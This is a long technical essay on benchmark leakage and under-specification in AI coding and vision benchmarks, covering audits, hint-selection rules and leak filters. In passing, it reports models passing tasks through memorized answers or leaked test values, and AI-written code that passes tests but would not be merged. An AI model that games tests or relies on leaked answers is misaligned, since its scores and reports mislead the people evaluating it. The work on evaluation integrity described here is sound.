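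All of these readings describe the benchmarks as they were in 2024, with models that are now far out of date. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and has advised other developers to do the same, because of contamination rather than leaky issues. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being, but Dan and colleagues found that this benchmark had leaks too, including instructions that copied expected values from the tests. Verified also remains in use. SWE-bench still maintains a leaderboard, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes an evaluation on 484 of the 500 tasks, using software it upgraded in February 2026.

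### Which check finds which leak

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most effort. Its entries are judgements based on how each check works and on the examples above, because nobody has tested all the checks on the same set of known leaks.

| Check | States the answer | Lists the steps | Narrows the candidates | Describes the behaviour completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared six-character runs | Yes, if it copies a large share of the text | Only if the wording matches | No | Rarely |
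| Answer patterns | Yes, if it uses a listed phrase or format | No | No | No |
| Search for exact paths, patches and commits | Yes, if it copies them exactly | Only if a step names a correct file | No | No |
| List of banned terms, then a check of each sentence | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, if the reviewer considers the whole text |
| Reconstruction by a model | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Only if the reconstructed text resembles the reference |
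| Reading by people who are looking for leaks | Yes | Yes | Often missed | Yes, if they also know what the input contains |

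## Deciding which details an instruction must keep

An author who deletes too many of the details that give something away makes the task unfair. Suppose the hidden tests for the library item call a Rust function named `fine_in_cents`, and the C program has no function with that name. A model could translate the program perfectly, name its function `calculate_fine`, and fail all twenty tests. The instruction therefore has to include the name, even though it comes from the reference solution. The tests also depend on the 10,000-day rule, but the instruction can leave that out because the model can find it in the C code.

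It is often unclear what a model could find or infer in a real repository. Since 2024, OpenAI has recommended two coding benchmarks and later withdrawn support for both, partly because both had tests that required things the instructions left out.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI first looked into the problem because it suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a review of 1,699 tasks, each rated by three developers. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI ruled out 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. One developer's severe rating was enough to rule out a task, so these figures probably overstate how many were unfair.

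In one of the unfair tasks, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The report doesn't mention a remedy. The developers decided to phase the argument out, and the hidden test requires a warning with their exact wording, including two version numbers. They settled on that wording in a discussion that the model isn't given.

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of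 the 138 and checked for features missing from the description in another 18.8%. Since OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for o3, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

One of the 82 involves making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name crashes before the tests start. Another comes from a change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

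Missing details can also reward memorization. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the notes for a later Django release. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Under-specification therefore lowers the scores of models that haven't seen the answer, which gives contaminated models an advantage.

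OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where human-written requirements were supposed to supply such details. The next day, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 of its tasks. Many requirements sections were over-specified, going far beyond what the tests needed and including implementation details that no test checked. Some of the tests were also wrong. In one task, the tests passed only if the operator "is not one of" returned false for a value that wasn't in the list, so a model that followed the requirements would fail.

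In OpenAI's own audit, in July 2026, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents that could run code in each repository reviewed these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

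The reviewers counted an unstated requirement as a fault only if it was "not reasonably inferable", and the agents studied nearby code and the repository's conventions before deciding. Some of the broken tasks had detailed instructions. One specified the format of a table of contents down to the individual spaces, but its example line began with one space and the tests required two, so a model that copied the example exactly would fail.

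OpenAI's figures also show that a broken task isn't necessarily impossible. The agents that reviewed the tasks found that about 30 of the 200 broken ones had weak tests, which make a task easier. A model that failed all of the other 170 could have scored at most 76.7%. But the best score had already reached 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the missing requirements, guessed them or remembered them, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

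### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

A benchmark can have this problem even if its developers write their own tasks and tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark that Bercovich reviews for, went through human review, automated checks and attempts to cheat before its release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). In 16, the instruction and the tests did not match. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Another fault, found in 8 tasks, was too little time or memory or an unsuitable environment. Some tasks had more than one fault.

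In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. The repair added the requirement to the instruction. (The Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement of the repaired version gives a different fault for the same task: the instruction asked for one dialect of the query language SQL and the tests expected another. The task may have had both.)

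After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upward, although no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Most of the rise probably came from fixing faulty tests, not from giving away answers. Five tasks went from pass rates of 15% or less to over 50%, and they account for 62.7% of the total change on the repaired tasks. The repairs to those five were mainly to the tests, which had been rejecting valid solutions that agents were already producing. The two weakest agents also scored slightly lower after the repairs, but they would probably have gained if the new instructions had contained the answers.

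When an instruction and its tests conflict, the task's author can change either one. Loosening a test that is too strict doesn't reveal anything to the model, but it can let wrong solutions pass. Buchanan and colleagues saw proposed repairs that only relaxed a text pattern until a particular answer passed, without settling what the task required. They required the tests to accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject the rest. If a repair changed a task's difficulty, they recorded the change and didn't try to restore the old pass rate, because it partly reflected the fault.

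They also used language models to search for faults, but the models were only good enough to suggest where to look. Their tool flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that people eventually repaired. This overlap overstates the tool's accuracy, because the tool had helped to produce the list of repairs. Repairs continued in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which fixed another 19 tasks that were unreliable or poorly specified.

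### Which names to reveal

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface sections from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. *FeatureBench* (2026) reports a similar experiment with function signatures and concludes that clear interfaces are critical. But scores would also drop if the removed details had given away part of the solution.

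*Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, published in October 2026, tries to separate these effects by dividing the design of a hint into two decisions. Selection is the choice of which names from the reference solution to reveal, and projection is the choice of how much to reveal about each one. The SWE-Bench Pro hints reveal many names and a lot about each, while those in Doc2Feat-Bench reveal fewer names and little else about them.

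For selection, the researchers propose a rule called DefUse. Let C be the code that the reference solution adds and T the code that the new tests add. If def(X) stands for the names that X defines and use(X) for the names that it uses, the hint contains

(def(C) ∩ use(T)) ∪ (def(T) ∩ use(C))

The first half of the rule covers names that the solution defines and the tests import, such as `get_annotation`. The second half covers names that the tests define and the solution has to use. For example, a test might define a fake plugin with a method called `on_load` and expect the model's code to call it. The rule leaves out helper functions that only the developers' own code calls, because a model could organize that part differently and still pass.

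The researchers compared this rule with three broader ones on 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. For every name, the hint included the same structural facts, such as the name's file and arguments. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Names revealed | Average per task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 8 | 77 |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 17 | 20 | 91 |
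| Doc2Feat-Bench rule | 4.8 | 26 | 21 | 92 |
| FEA-Bench rule | 7.7 | 27 | 27 | 94 |
| Imitation of SWE-Bench Pro | 17.2 | 29 | 29 | 95 |

DefUse reveals nothing for about half of these tasks, because their tests don't use any new names. Its 1.2 names per task helped GPT-5.6 Luna nearly as much as the 17.2 in the longer lists, but DeepSeek and MiniMax gained more from them. If DefUse already includes every new name that the tests depend on, the extra names can't be preventing correct solutions from failing because of a naming error. They are probably helping the weaker models decide how to divide up the work, which the benchmark should leave to them.

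### How much to reveal about each name

For projection, the researchers propose a format called Declaration. It gives the name, its type (such as function or class), the file it belongs in, whether that file is new, and the signature if it has one. One SWE-Bench Pro task adds a feature to Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that picks a suitable language setting. The hint for its main function consists of these facts:

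- the name, `get_best_parsable_locale`, and that it is a function
- the file, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`, and that it is new
- the signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`

A fuller version of the hint adds the system command the function should run, the settings it should prefer and the error it should raise. These descriptions make the complete hint for the task thirteen times as long. Some of the added detail gives away the method, since a model could have worked out for itself how to list the available settings. But the short version doesn't mention the error, which the model needs to know about if a hidden test checks for it.

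To see which parts of a hint matter, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash different combinations of those parts on 68 tasks where DefUse had selected at least one name. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions in the hints after seeing the reference solution, giving each name one sentence about what it does and a paragraph about its behaviour, special cases and any constraints that the tests implied.

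| Hint | Solved, out of 68 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.3% |
| Name | 15 | 22.1% |
| Name and type | 14 | 20.6% |
| Declaration | 20 | 29.4% |
| Name and descriptions | 29 | 42.6% |
| Declaration and descriptions | 49 | 72.1% |
| "Oracle" hint, apparently an upper limit | 60 | 88.2% |

The researchers consider the rise to 29.4% fair and think that at least part of the further rise to 72.1% comes from giving away the solution. The scores can't show this, because a description might instead supply a requirement that the tests enforce. So they had a language model judge the content of the hints directly.

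The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each part of a hint on three scales from 0 to 3. Necessity (N) measures how hard it would be to obtain the detail without the reference solution. It is 0 if the task description contains the detail, 1 if a search of the repository would find it, 2 if the repository's conventions suggest it, and 3 if the developers could have chosen anything. Disclosure (D) is 0 for a name or location, 1 for a description of behaviour, 2 for a method and 3 for something close to a copy of the code. Guidance (G) runs from 0 for a bare fact to 3 for an instruction that the model can simply follow. The researchers combine them into a "hint value margin":

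HVM = N − max(D, G)

A function name that the developers made up would score 3 − 0 = 3. A step-by-step account of their algorithm might score 3 for necessity but also 3 for guidance, for a margin of 0. These are the average scores:

| Part of the hint | N | D | G | HVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +2.45 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 | +1.76 |
| Type | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.54 |
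| Whether the file is new | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.62 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.19 |
| One-sentence description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 | +0.03 |
| Paragraph about behaviour | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 | −0.13 |

The last three margins are too close to zero to distinguish from it.

These scores support the Declaration format less than they seem to. Names and signatures score 0 for disclosure because the judge's guidelines assign 0 to that kind of information, saying it "is not leakage". The descriptions do contain more of the solution, but the judge rated them inconsistently. Its three ratings of the same item all agreed 94% of the time for signatures but only 41–42% for descriptions.

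Necessity here measures only whether a model could find a detail, not whether the tests require it. The name of an internal helper function could get the highest possible margin, although no test uses it. The margin is therefore useful only after a step that removes such names, as DefUse did in this study. File paths have a margin near zero, but if a Python test imports a function from a particular file, a model that puts the function elsewhere will fail.

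### How far to trust the hint experiments

The researchers had the resources for only one attempt per task with each kind of hint, and they warn against reading much into small differences. They ran the 131 tasks without hints twice, once for each of two comparisons. DeepSeek solved 11 tasks and then 14, MiniMax 8 and then 12, and GPT-5.6 Luna 77 and then 85. Luna's score differed by 8 tasks under the same conditions, and the whole benefit of DefUse with Declaration was 14 tasks, so the differences of one to four tasks between DefUse and the broader rules mean little for that model.

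The published tables may also contain an error. For FEA-Bench, the results with names alone are identical to the results with full declarations for all three models and all five selection rules. All 15 pairs of numbers are unlikely to match by chance, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

The gain from Declaration looks more reliable because all three models improved. On the 68 tasks, DeepSeek went from 7 solved to 20, MiniMax from 2 to 10 and Luna from 38 to 50. Names alone didn't help Luna (37 solved). That makes sense if the tests import functions from particular files, since a correctly named function in the wrong file still fails.

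The 72.1% is much harder to interpret. In a different experiment, the same model was given the same kinds of information about the same names for the same 68 tasks, but in another layout, and it solved 19 tasks (27.9%) instead of 49. The researchers caution against comparing the two results because the layouts differ, but if layout can make a difference of 30 tasks, the jump from 29.4% to 72.1% can't measure how much the descriptions leak. Luna's score fell from 73.5% with Declaration to 57.4% with the full hints, about the same as with no hint. Perhaps the long descriptions distracted it, or luck played a part. Either way, a hint can contain much of the solution without raising the score, so an author can't conclude that a hint is harmless just because models don't benefit from it.

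### Exact strings and values

The researchers also claim that DefUse is sufficient, meaning that no name it leaves out can cause a correct solution to fail. This claim is reasonable for names, but tests also check things the rule doesn't cover. DefUse would have revealed `get_annotation`, but not the wording of the scikit-learn warning or the second space in the table of contents.

Dan and colleagues found a similar case in a SWE-Bench Pro task from the vuls project. The instruction says to use the name of an application's folder if no better name is available. Two of the four agents they tested did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample`, because the developers' code removes the `.app` ending. That step isn't in the instruction, and a perfect list of function names would not have supplied it.

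An author who uses DefUse should therefore also list every literal value the tests compare against, including error messages, dictionary keys, file formats and rounding. For each value, as for each name, the author should check whether a test depends on it and whether the model could get it from the instruction, the input or ordinary conventions.

| Detail | Do the tests depend on it? | Could the model work it out? | What to do |
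|---|---|---|---|
| The name `get_annotation` | Yes | No | State the name and its file |
| Removing `.app` from the folder name | Yes | No | State it, or accept both answers |
| The 10,000-day rule in the C program | Yes | Yes, from the code | Leave it out |
| A helper function that only the developers' code calls | No | No | Leave it out |
| The command that lists language settings | Only if a test imitates that command | Probably | Leave it out unless a test needs it |

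For some tasks, no choice of details works well. The scikit-learn instruction could include the exact warning, but that would also reveal the developers' decision to phase out the argument, which is most of the solution. Even if the tests accepted any wording of the warning, a model that made the argument work again, as the bug report seems to request, would still fail. The instruction would have to state the developers' decision, and the task would then measure only whether the model can carry it out.

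### Requirements that a developer would take for granted

So far, fairness has meant telling the model anything it couldn't work out. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* (2026), Gabor argues that benchmarks can tell the model too much. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a small version of git, the program developers use to track changes to their code. The result passed some simple tests, but it let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, a dangerous fault that the instructions hadn't ruled out.

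If Gabor added a test for it, he would have to call his own test too strict, unless he also added the requirement to the instructions. But if he did this for every side effect and special case, the model would only have to follow a list, and a good developer is supposed to think of such things without one. He suggests that benchmark authors leave out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and see which ones models miss. A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, made the same mistake in 75% of a small number of runs.

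There is some evidence that this matters outside benchmarks. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had software maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, so they evidently cared about things the tests didn't check. METR doesn't see this as a fundamental limit on what models can do, and thinks better prompting or human feedback might help.

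A reader of Gabor's post objected that the requirement might not be so obvious. A reasonable developer might agree that the finished program must not touch outside files but leave the check out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader also guessed that models would do much better if the instructions described the program as production code for a valuable company. As a compromise, the instruction's author could state the program's purpose and let the model infer the requirement. For example, "Other people will run this on their own computers" gives a model a reason to think about safety without mentioning folders.

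Unstated requirements are much harder to defend when nobody could infer them. In ProgramBench, a model must recreate a program from its documentation and from running it, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* points out that the tests for one program, a tool for biological sequences, use two commands that the documentation available to the model doesn't mention, so a model has little reason to try them. The post recommends testing mostly what a model can "reasonably find", but admits that people may disagree about what that includes.

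The instructions mention neither Gabor's missing check nor the undocumented commands, but a developer who knows what git is for might think of the check. An author who isn't sure whether to state a requirement could show the instruction to several developers who haven't seen the tests and ask what they would make sure the program does. The requirement can stay unstated if nearly all of them mention it, but if hardly any do, the author should state it or drop the test. Scoring these requirements separately would also help, because you can't tell from a single pass-or-fail score whether a model left out a safety check or couldn't write the program.

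Another option is to let the model ask for missing details. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* mentions Ambig-SWE, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice that a task is missing information and request it. Developers also have to do this, but it is a different ability from guessing correctly, and benchmark designers should make clear which one they are measuring.

### Build instructions

An instruction can also include details unrelated to the solution, such as how to compile the project and run its existing tests. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the effect of this information using 112 real bugs, most of them security flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.0 tried to fix each bug twice, once with the evaluators' build and test scripts and once without them. The main check was whether an input known to trigger the bug still did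 so.

| Language | Fixed without the scripts | Fixed with the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 18 of 25 (72.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Go | 45 of 62 (72.6%) | 43 of 62 (69.4%) |
| Rust | 20 of 25 (80.0%) | 21 of 25 (84.0%) |
| All | 83 of 112 (74.1%) | 87 of 112 (77.7%) |

The 20-point gain for C and C++ is the study's best-known number, but it comes from five bugs in a single run, and the overall gain was under 4 points. A larger gain for C and C++ is still plausible, because Go and Rust projects nearly all use the same standard commands, which a model already knows. Each C or C++ project has its own setup, and a model must work it out before it can check its fix.

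Whether the scripts count as leakage depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. They contain nothing about the bug or how to fix it, and a developer joining the project would normally get the same information from a colleague or the documentation. For a benchmark of bug fixing, they are ordinary working information, and without them the benchmark would also test whether the model can figure out how to build the project. But if the benchmark is meant to show that a model can take over an unfamiliar C project without help, figuring out the build is part of the job, and the scripts are over-specification.

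Another of their experiments comes closer to a real leak. For the Go bugs, they showed the model the short program that triggers the bug, which the evaluators also used to score the fix. The number of bugs that passed this check rose from 43 to 59 out of 62. The model didn't see the stricter tests that each project's developers had written to check that the fixed program behaves as intended. On those tests, the number rose only from 26 to 30, so most of the extra fixes stopped the known failure but didn't pass the developers' tests.

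The same comparison is less informative for the build scripts because the numbers are small, with C and C++ fixes that passed the developers' tests going from 7 to 9. Le and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors publish the exact prompt, including any task-specific instructions, and report scores both with and without aids such as build scripts. Readers who disagree about whether the scripts belong in the task can then use the score that fits their question.

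## Removing leaky items from a benchmark

An author who finds a detail that reveals too much can delete the detail or drop the whole item. Deleting the detail is better if a fair task remains. Without its extra paragraph, the long library instruction becomes "Translate this C program into Rust", which is still a good task. But if a question asks for the colour of a banana and the photograph shows a yellow one, rewording the question won't make the photograph necessary, so the author has to find a picture of a green banana or drop the question.

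Sometimes the leak comes from how answers are distributed across items. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2, though each question may be sound on its own. The benchmark's designer can only drop some of them or add questions with other answers. If the answer options are leaky, the designer can also remove them and have the model answer in its own words. When DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) did this to the diagram questions in AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Leaky options probably don't explain the whole fall, because naming an answer is harder than recognizing it, even for a model that has read the diagram.

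When a benchmark has thousands of items, its authors usually filter them by rule. They run some models without the input and drop the items that the models still answer correctly. The rule has to specify which models to run, how many times to run them, and what pass rate triggers removal.

### How many sound questions a filter removes

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions and none of them gives away its answer, so a model that isn't shown the input can only guess. The model will get about 250 right in one run, and an author who drops those will lose a quarter of a good benchmark. If the author drops only the questions that the model gets right in three independent runs, the expected loss is about 16 questions (1,000 divided by 4³).

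Stricter rules also leave more leaky questions in the benchmark. The last column of this table shows this effect for 1,000 leaky questions whose wording rules out two of the four options, so that the model guesses between the other two.

| Drop the question if the model is right in | Sound questions dropped | Leaky questions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 250 | 500 |
| All of three runs | 16 | 125 |
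| Any of three runs | 578 | 875 |
| At least two of four runs | 262 | 688 |
| More than half of 40 runs | Fewer than 1 | 437 |

All of these figures are for independent guesses. The "any" rule wrongly removes the most items, and it removes more with every added run. *DatBench* points out that if a question has N options, the chance that at least one of M guesses is right is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

The rule of three correct runs works well when leaks give away the full answer. In the earlier example, a model answered 92 of 200 questions correctly without the photographs. If 56 questions give the answer away and the rest are sound, the rule removes about 58, nearly all of them leaky. A new run without the photographs on the remaining 142 would score about 25%. But the model could also get 92 correct if the wording of 168 questions rules out two options and the rest are sound. In that case the rule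 removes only about 22 questions, and a new run on the others still scores about 46%. Even a perfect filter would leave only 32 questions, so the author would have to rewrite the leaky ones.

After filtering a benchmark, the author should always run the model again on the remaining questions instead of reusing its old answers. If the filter dropped every question the model got right the first time, the old answers to the rest are all wrong, so the model's recorded score is zero even if it would guess a quarter of those questions correctly on a new run.

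### Why repeated runs are not independent

If a model gives the same answer to each question on every run, the rule of three correct runs removes 250 sound questions instead of 16. Shuffling the options brings the number back to 16 only if the model repeats its answers because it prefers a particular letter.

An experiment by Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gives some idea of how much shuffling helps. They trained an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, on 5,000 questions from one benchmark. They then showed it only the answer options, without the questions, for those 5,000 and for 5,000 others from a different benchmark. Each set of options appeared in four random orders. The aim was to detect the questions that the model had trained on, so any of the others that it got right often enough were false alarms. Their precision and recall figures imply these rates:

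| Correct runs required, out of four | False alarms | Expected from independent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Three | 15.7% | 5.1% |
| Four | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first row is not very informative, because a model that repeats its guesses would also trigger the rule about a quarter of the time. When the rule requires four correct runs, false alarms are about thirteen times as common as they would be with independent guesses. Some of these questions may have been answerable from their options, which would also raise the rate. Still, shuffling clearly helped. A single run with the options in their original order flagged 29%, and repeating it would have changed nothing, because the scoring method always picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

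Using models from several companies also helps, although models with similar training data may be biased towards the same answers. Another approach uses the model's confidence. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) treats a correct answer without the image as luck if the model gave every option a probability below 65%, and adds human checks. This keeps many sound questions, but it would also miss a leak that leaves two options equally likely, since each would get a probability of about 50%.

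The filter needs models that will answer without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 4,751 questions, and GPT-5.5 returned an empty response 78.9% of the time, perhaps partly because of a tight limit on output length. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the prompt unchanged. It is therefore worth trying both prompts on a sample of questions before choosing one.

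### Filters in use

Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, MMGist, by filtering 23,250 questions from 18 existing benchmarks in three steps.

| Step | Questions dropped | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Five models without images, eight runs each: average above 50% (80% for yes/no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Twelve models with images, eight runs each: average above 90% | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Wrong answers, ambiguous wording and unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

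Only the first step checked for leaks. The second removed questions so easy that they didn't distinguish between current models. In the third, simple rules flagged 5,477 suspicious questions, such as those that every model got wrong. Five models then judged each flagged question in two rounds, and human experts reviewed the questions that at least three of the five marked as faulty.

The first step is a version of the 40-run rule. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a stricter threshold, dropping questions if the models' average score without the image is at least two thirds. This rule and another that drops questions every model gets right removed 115,916 of 386,324 items (30.0%) from 43 benchmarks.

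Asadi and colleagues use the riskier "any" rule. Their method, B-Clean, drops a question if any of the models being compared answers it correctly in one run without the image. With three models, it removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, for example, shrank from 1,730 questions to 428. Three models that only guessed would remove 58% of sound four-option questions, so lucky guesses may account for much of the loss.

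Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and compared the results with random guessing. The rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but would have flagged 69.9% if the models had guessed at random. The actual rate was lower because the models sometimes declined to answer. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86.2% and 96.9%. These results provide almost no evidence about leakage. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which is much more informative because a model can rarely guess an open answer.

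Cao and colleagues prune benchmarks by showing models only the answer options, without the question. This can detect options that reveal which one is correct, or option sets that a model has memorized, but not a question whose wording gives the answer away. They drop a question if any of 17 models picks the right option in at least two of four runs with the options shuffled. If all 17 models guessed independently, only about 6 of 1,000 sound questions would remain.

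In practice, the models' guesses overlapped, so more questions remained. Cao and colleagues don't report how many, but their scores for ARC, a set of school science questions, are consistent with 1,165 questions before pruning and 460 after. They left one benchmark, C-Eval, out of the results because too few of its questions remained. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a text, the average score fell by 22.77 points. They attribute most of the models' success at answering without seeing the questions to contamination. Their training experiment shows that contamination can have this effect, but HellaSwag's wrong options are machine-written, so models may also recognize the human-written one by its style.

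Other filters check the text instead of counting correct answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company selected training tasks for its Beam model. Reflection used string comparison and a language model judge to find web-search questions that revealed the answer, and dropped them. It also dropped questions that a model could answer without searching. For coding tasks, it rewrote the descriptions it could repair, reassessed them and excluded tasks that still had serious faults. The report doesn't give the number of questions dropped for leakage.

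Reflection could remove tasks aggressively because it started with several million and needed fewer than a million. Some of its rules would be risky in a benchmark. For example, it removed mathematics and science questions whose answers were unusually common across the pool, such as 0, 1 or π. If a benchmark did this and model developers knew, the absence of those answers would become a clue.

A judge's instructions can also make a filter too lenient. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of memory for long conversations with images, uses a judge to reject questions that are answerable from the text alone. The judge must list the passages that reveal the answer, which would also help an author repair the question. However, its prompt instructs it to pass a question if the text allows only an educated guess. *MemLens* presents the filter as a guarantee against guessing by strong models that see only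 the text, but the filter can't guarantee this because it accepts questions with text clues that narrow the answer without revealing it.

### Whether filtering works

Dropping questions that models answer without the input will nearly always lower their score without it. A better test of the removal is whether the gap between the scores with and without the input grows more than it would after dropping the same number of questions at random.

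Brown and colleagues ran this test on VSI-Bench. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, using only statistics about the answers. For example, dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension and hardly vary, so a model can answer "90" without watching the video. The filter for object sizes drops questions whose answer is close to the average for that kind of object. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, leaving a set called VSI-Bench-Debiased.

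They tested it on the video model they had trained on similar questions. The model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos. Its score with the videos also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7, presumably because it had been using the same shortcuts there. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. They also tried an automatic version, which repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and then measures how predictable the rest are.

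| Method | Questions removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal, average of ten tries | 54% | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Automatic, across question types | 19.5% | 12.4 |

The choice of questions evidently mattered. The hand-written filters also didn't use the video model's answers, so those answers didn't affect which questions the model was tested on. But the effect varied by model. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, and by 2.2 for InternVL3-9B, but shrank by 0.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. It grew most for the two models that had scored highest without the videos.

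On MMMU, filtering made no clear difference. Brown and colleagues ranked its 847 multiple-choice questions by how much a small language model improved on them after training on the text of the others, and removed the top 100. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but when they removed 100 questions at random 1,000 times, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

The difference probably comes from the kind of shortcut in each benchmark. VSI-Bench has patterns across its questions, so a filter can remove the questions where a pattern gives the right answer. Models that succeed on MMMU without the images rely mostly on knowledge, so a ranking by improvement was close to a random order. A filter that uses the answers of strong models would remove far more of MMMU. Yuan and colleagues kept only 15.7% of it after all three of their steps.

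The MMMU result is also weak evidence. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either, so it might not have grown on MMMU even with a good filter. Brown and colleagues removed only 11% of MMMU, while automatically removing 19.5% of VSI-Bench had no effect on the gap.

Even the successful filter left shortcuts behind. Training on similar questions still raised the video model's score on VSI-Bench-Debiased from 20.3 to 32.0 when it answered without the videos. Filtering can also create new patterns. For example, if every remaining object has an unusual size, a model can learn to avoid the average size. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating their training test on the filtered questions before releasing such a set, though they didn't repeat it themselves.

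### What filtering costs

Each cost of filtering is easier to see with a held-out model, meaning one that took no part in the filter.

The simplest drawback of removing questions is that scores become less precise. B-Clean cut MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, from 1,042 questions to 240, which widens the 95% interval around a score of 50% from about ±3 points to ±6. Chance could easily explain why the ranking of Asadi and colleagues' three models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that shortcuts had inflated the original ranking. After filtering, the models that changed places were about 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about 10 on the other benchmark. An author can check whether two held-out models that clearly differed on the full benchmark still differ by more than the uncertainty on the filtered one.

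A filter also changes the mix of question types. VSI-Bench-Debiased lost 85.7% of its medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. MMGist kept 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. To check whether the new mix affects scores, a benchmark's author can average a held-out model's scores on each question type, weighted by the original proportions. If the result is far from the model's plain average on the filtered set, the mix is affecting the score. This correction is imprecise for types with few questions left, such as medium-difficulty relative direction, which has 54.

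Filters go out of date as models improve. MMMU-Pro removed questions that language models could answer from the text alone, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 (48%) correctly without the images. Guessing would give 25%. Testing each new model on the remaining questions without the input shows whether the filter still works. If the model scores well above chance, the benchmark needs filtering again, and the older models need new scores on the smaller set.

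The last drawback is bias against the models used in the filter. B-Clean keeps only questions that all of these models got wrong without the image. If a model gives the same answer with the image, it will be wrong again. On the filtered MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% or more expected from random guessing on questions with at most five options. A model that wasn't used in the filter wouldn't have this disadvantage, and Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing its score with those of the models that were.

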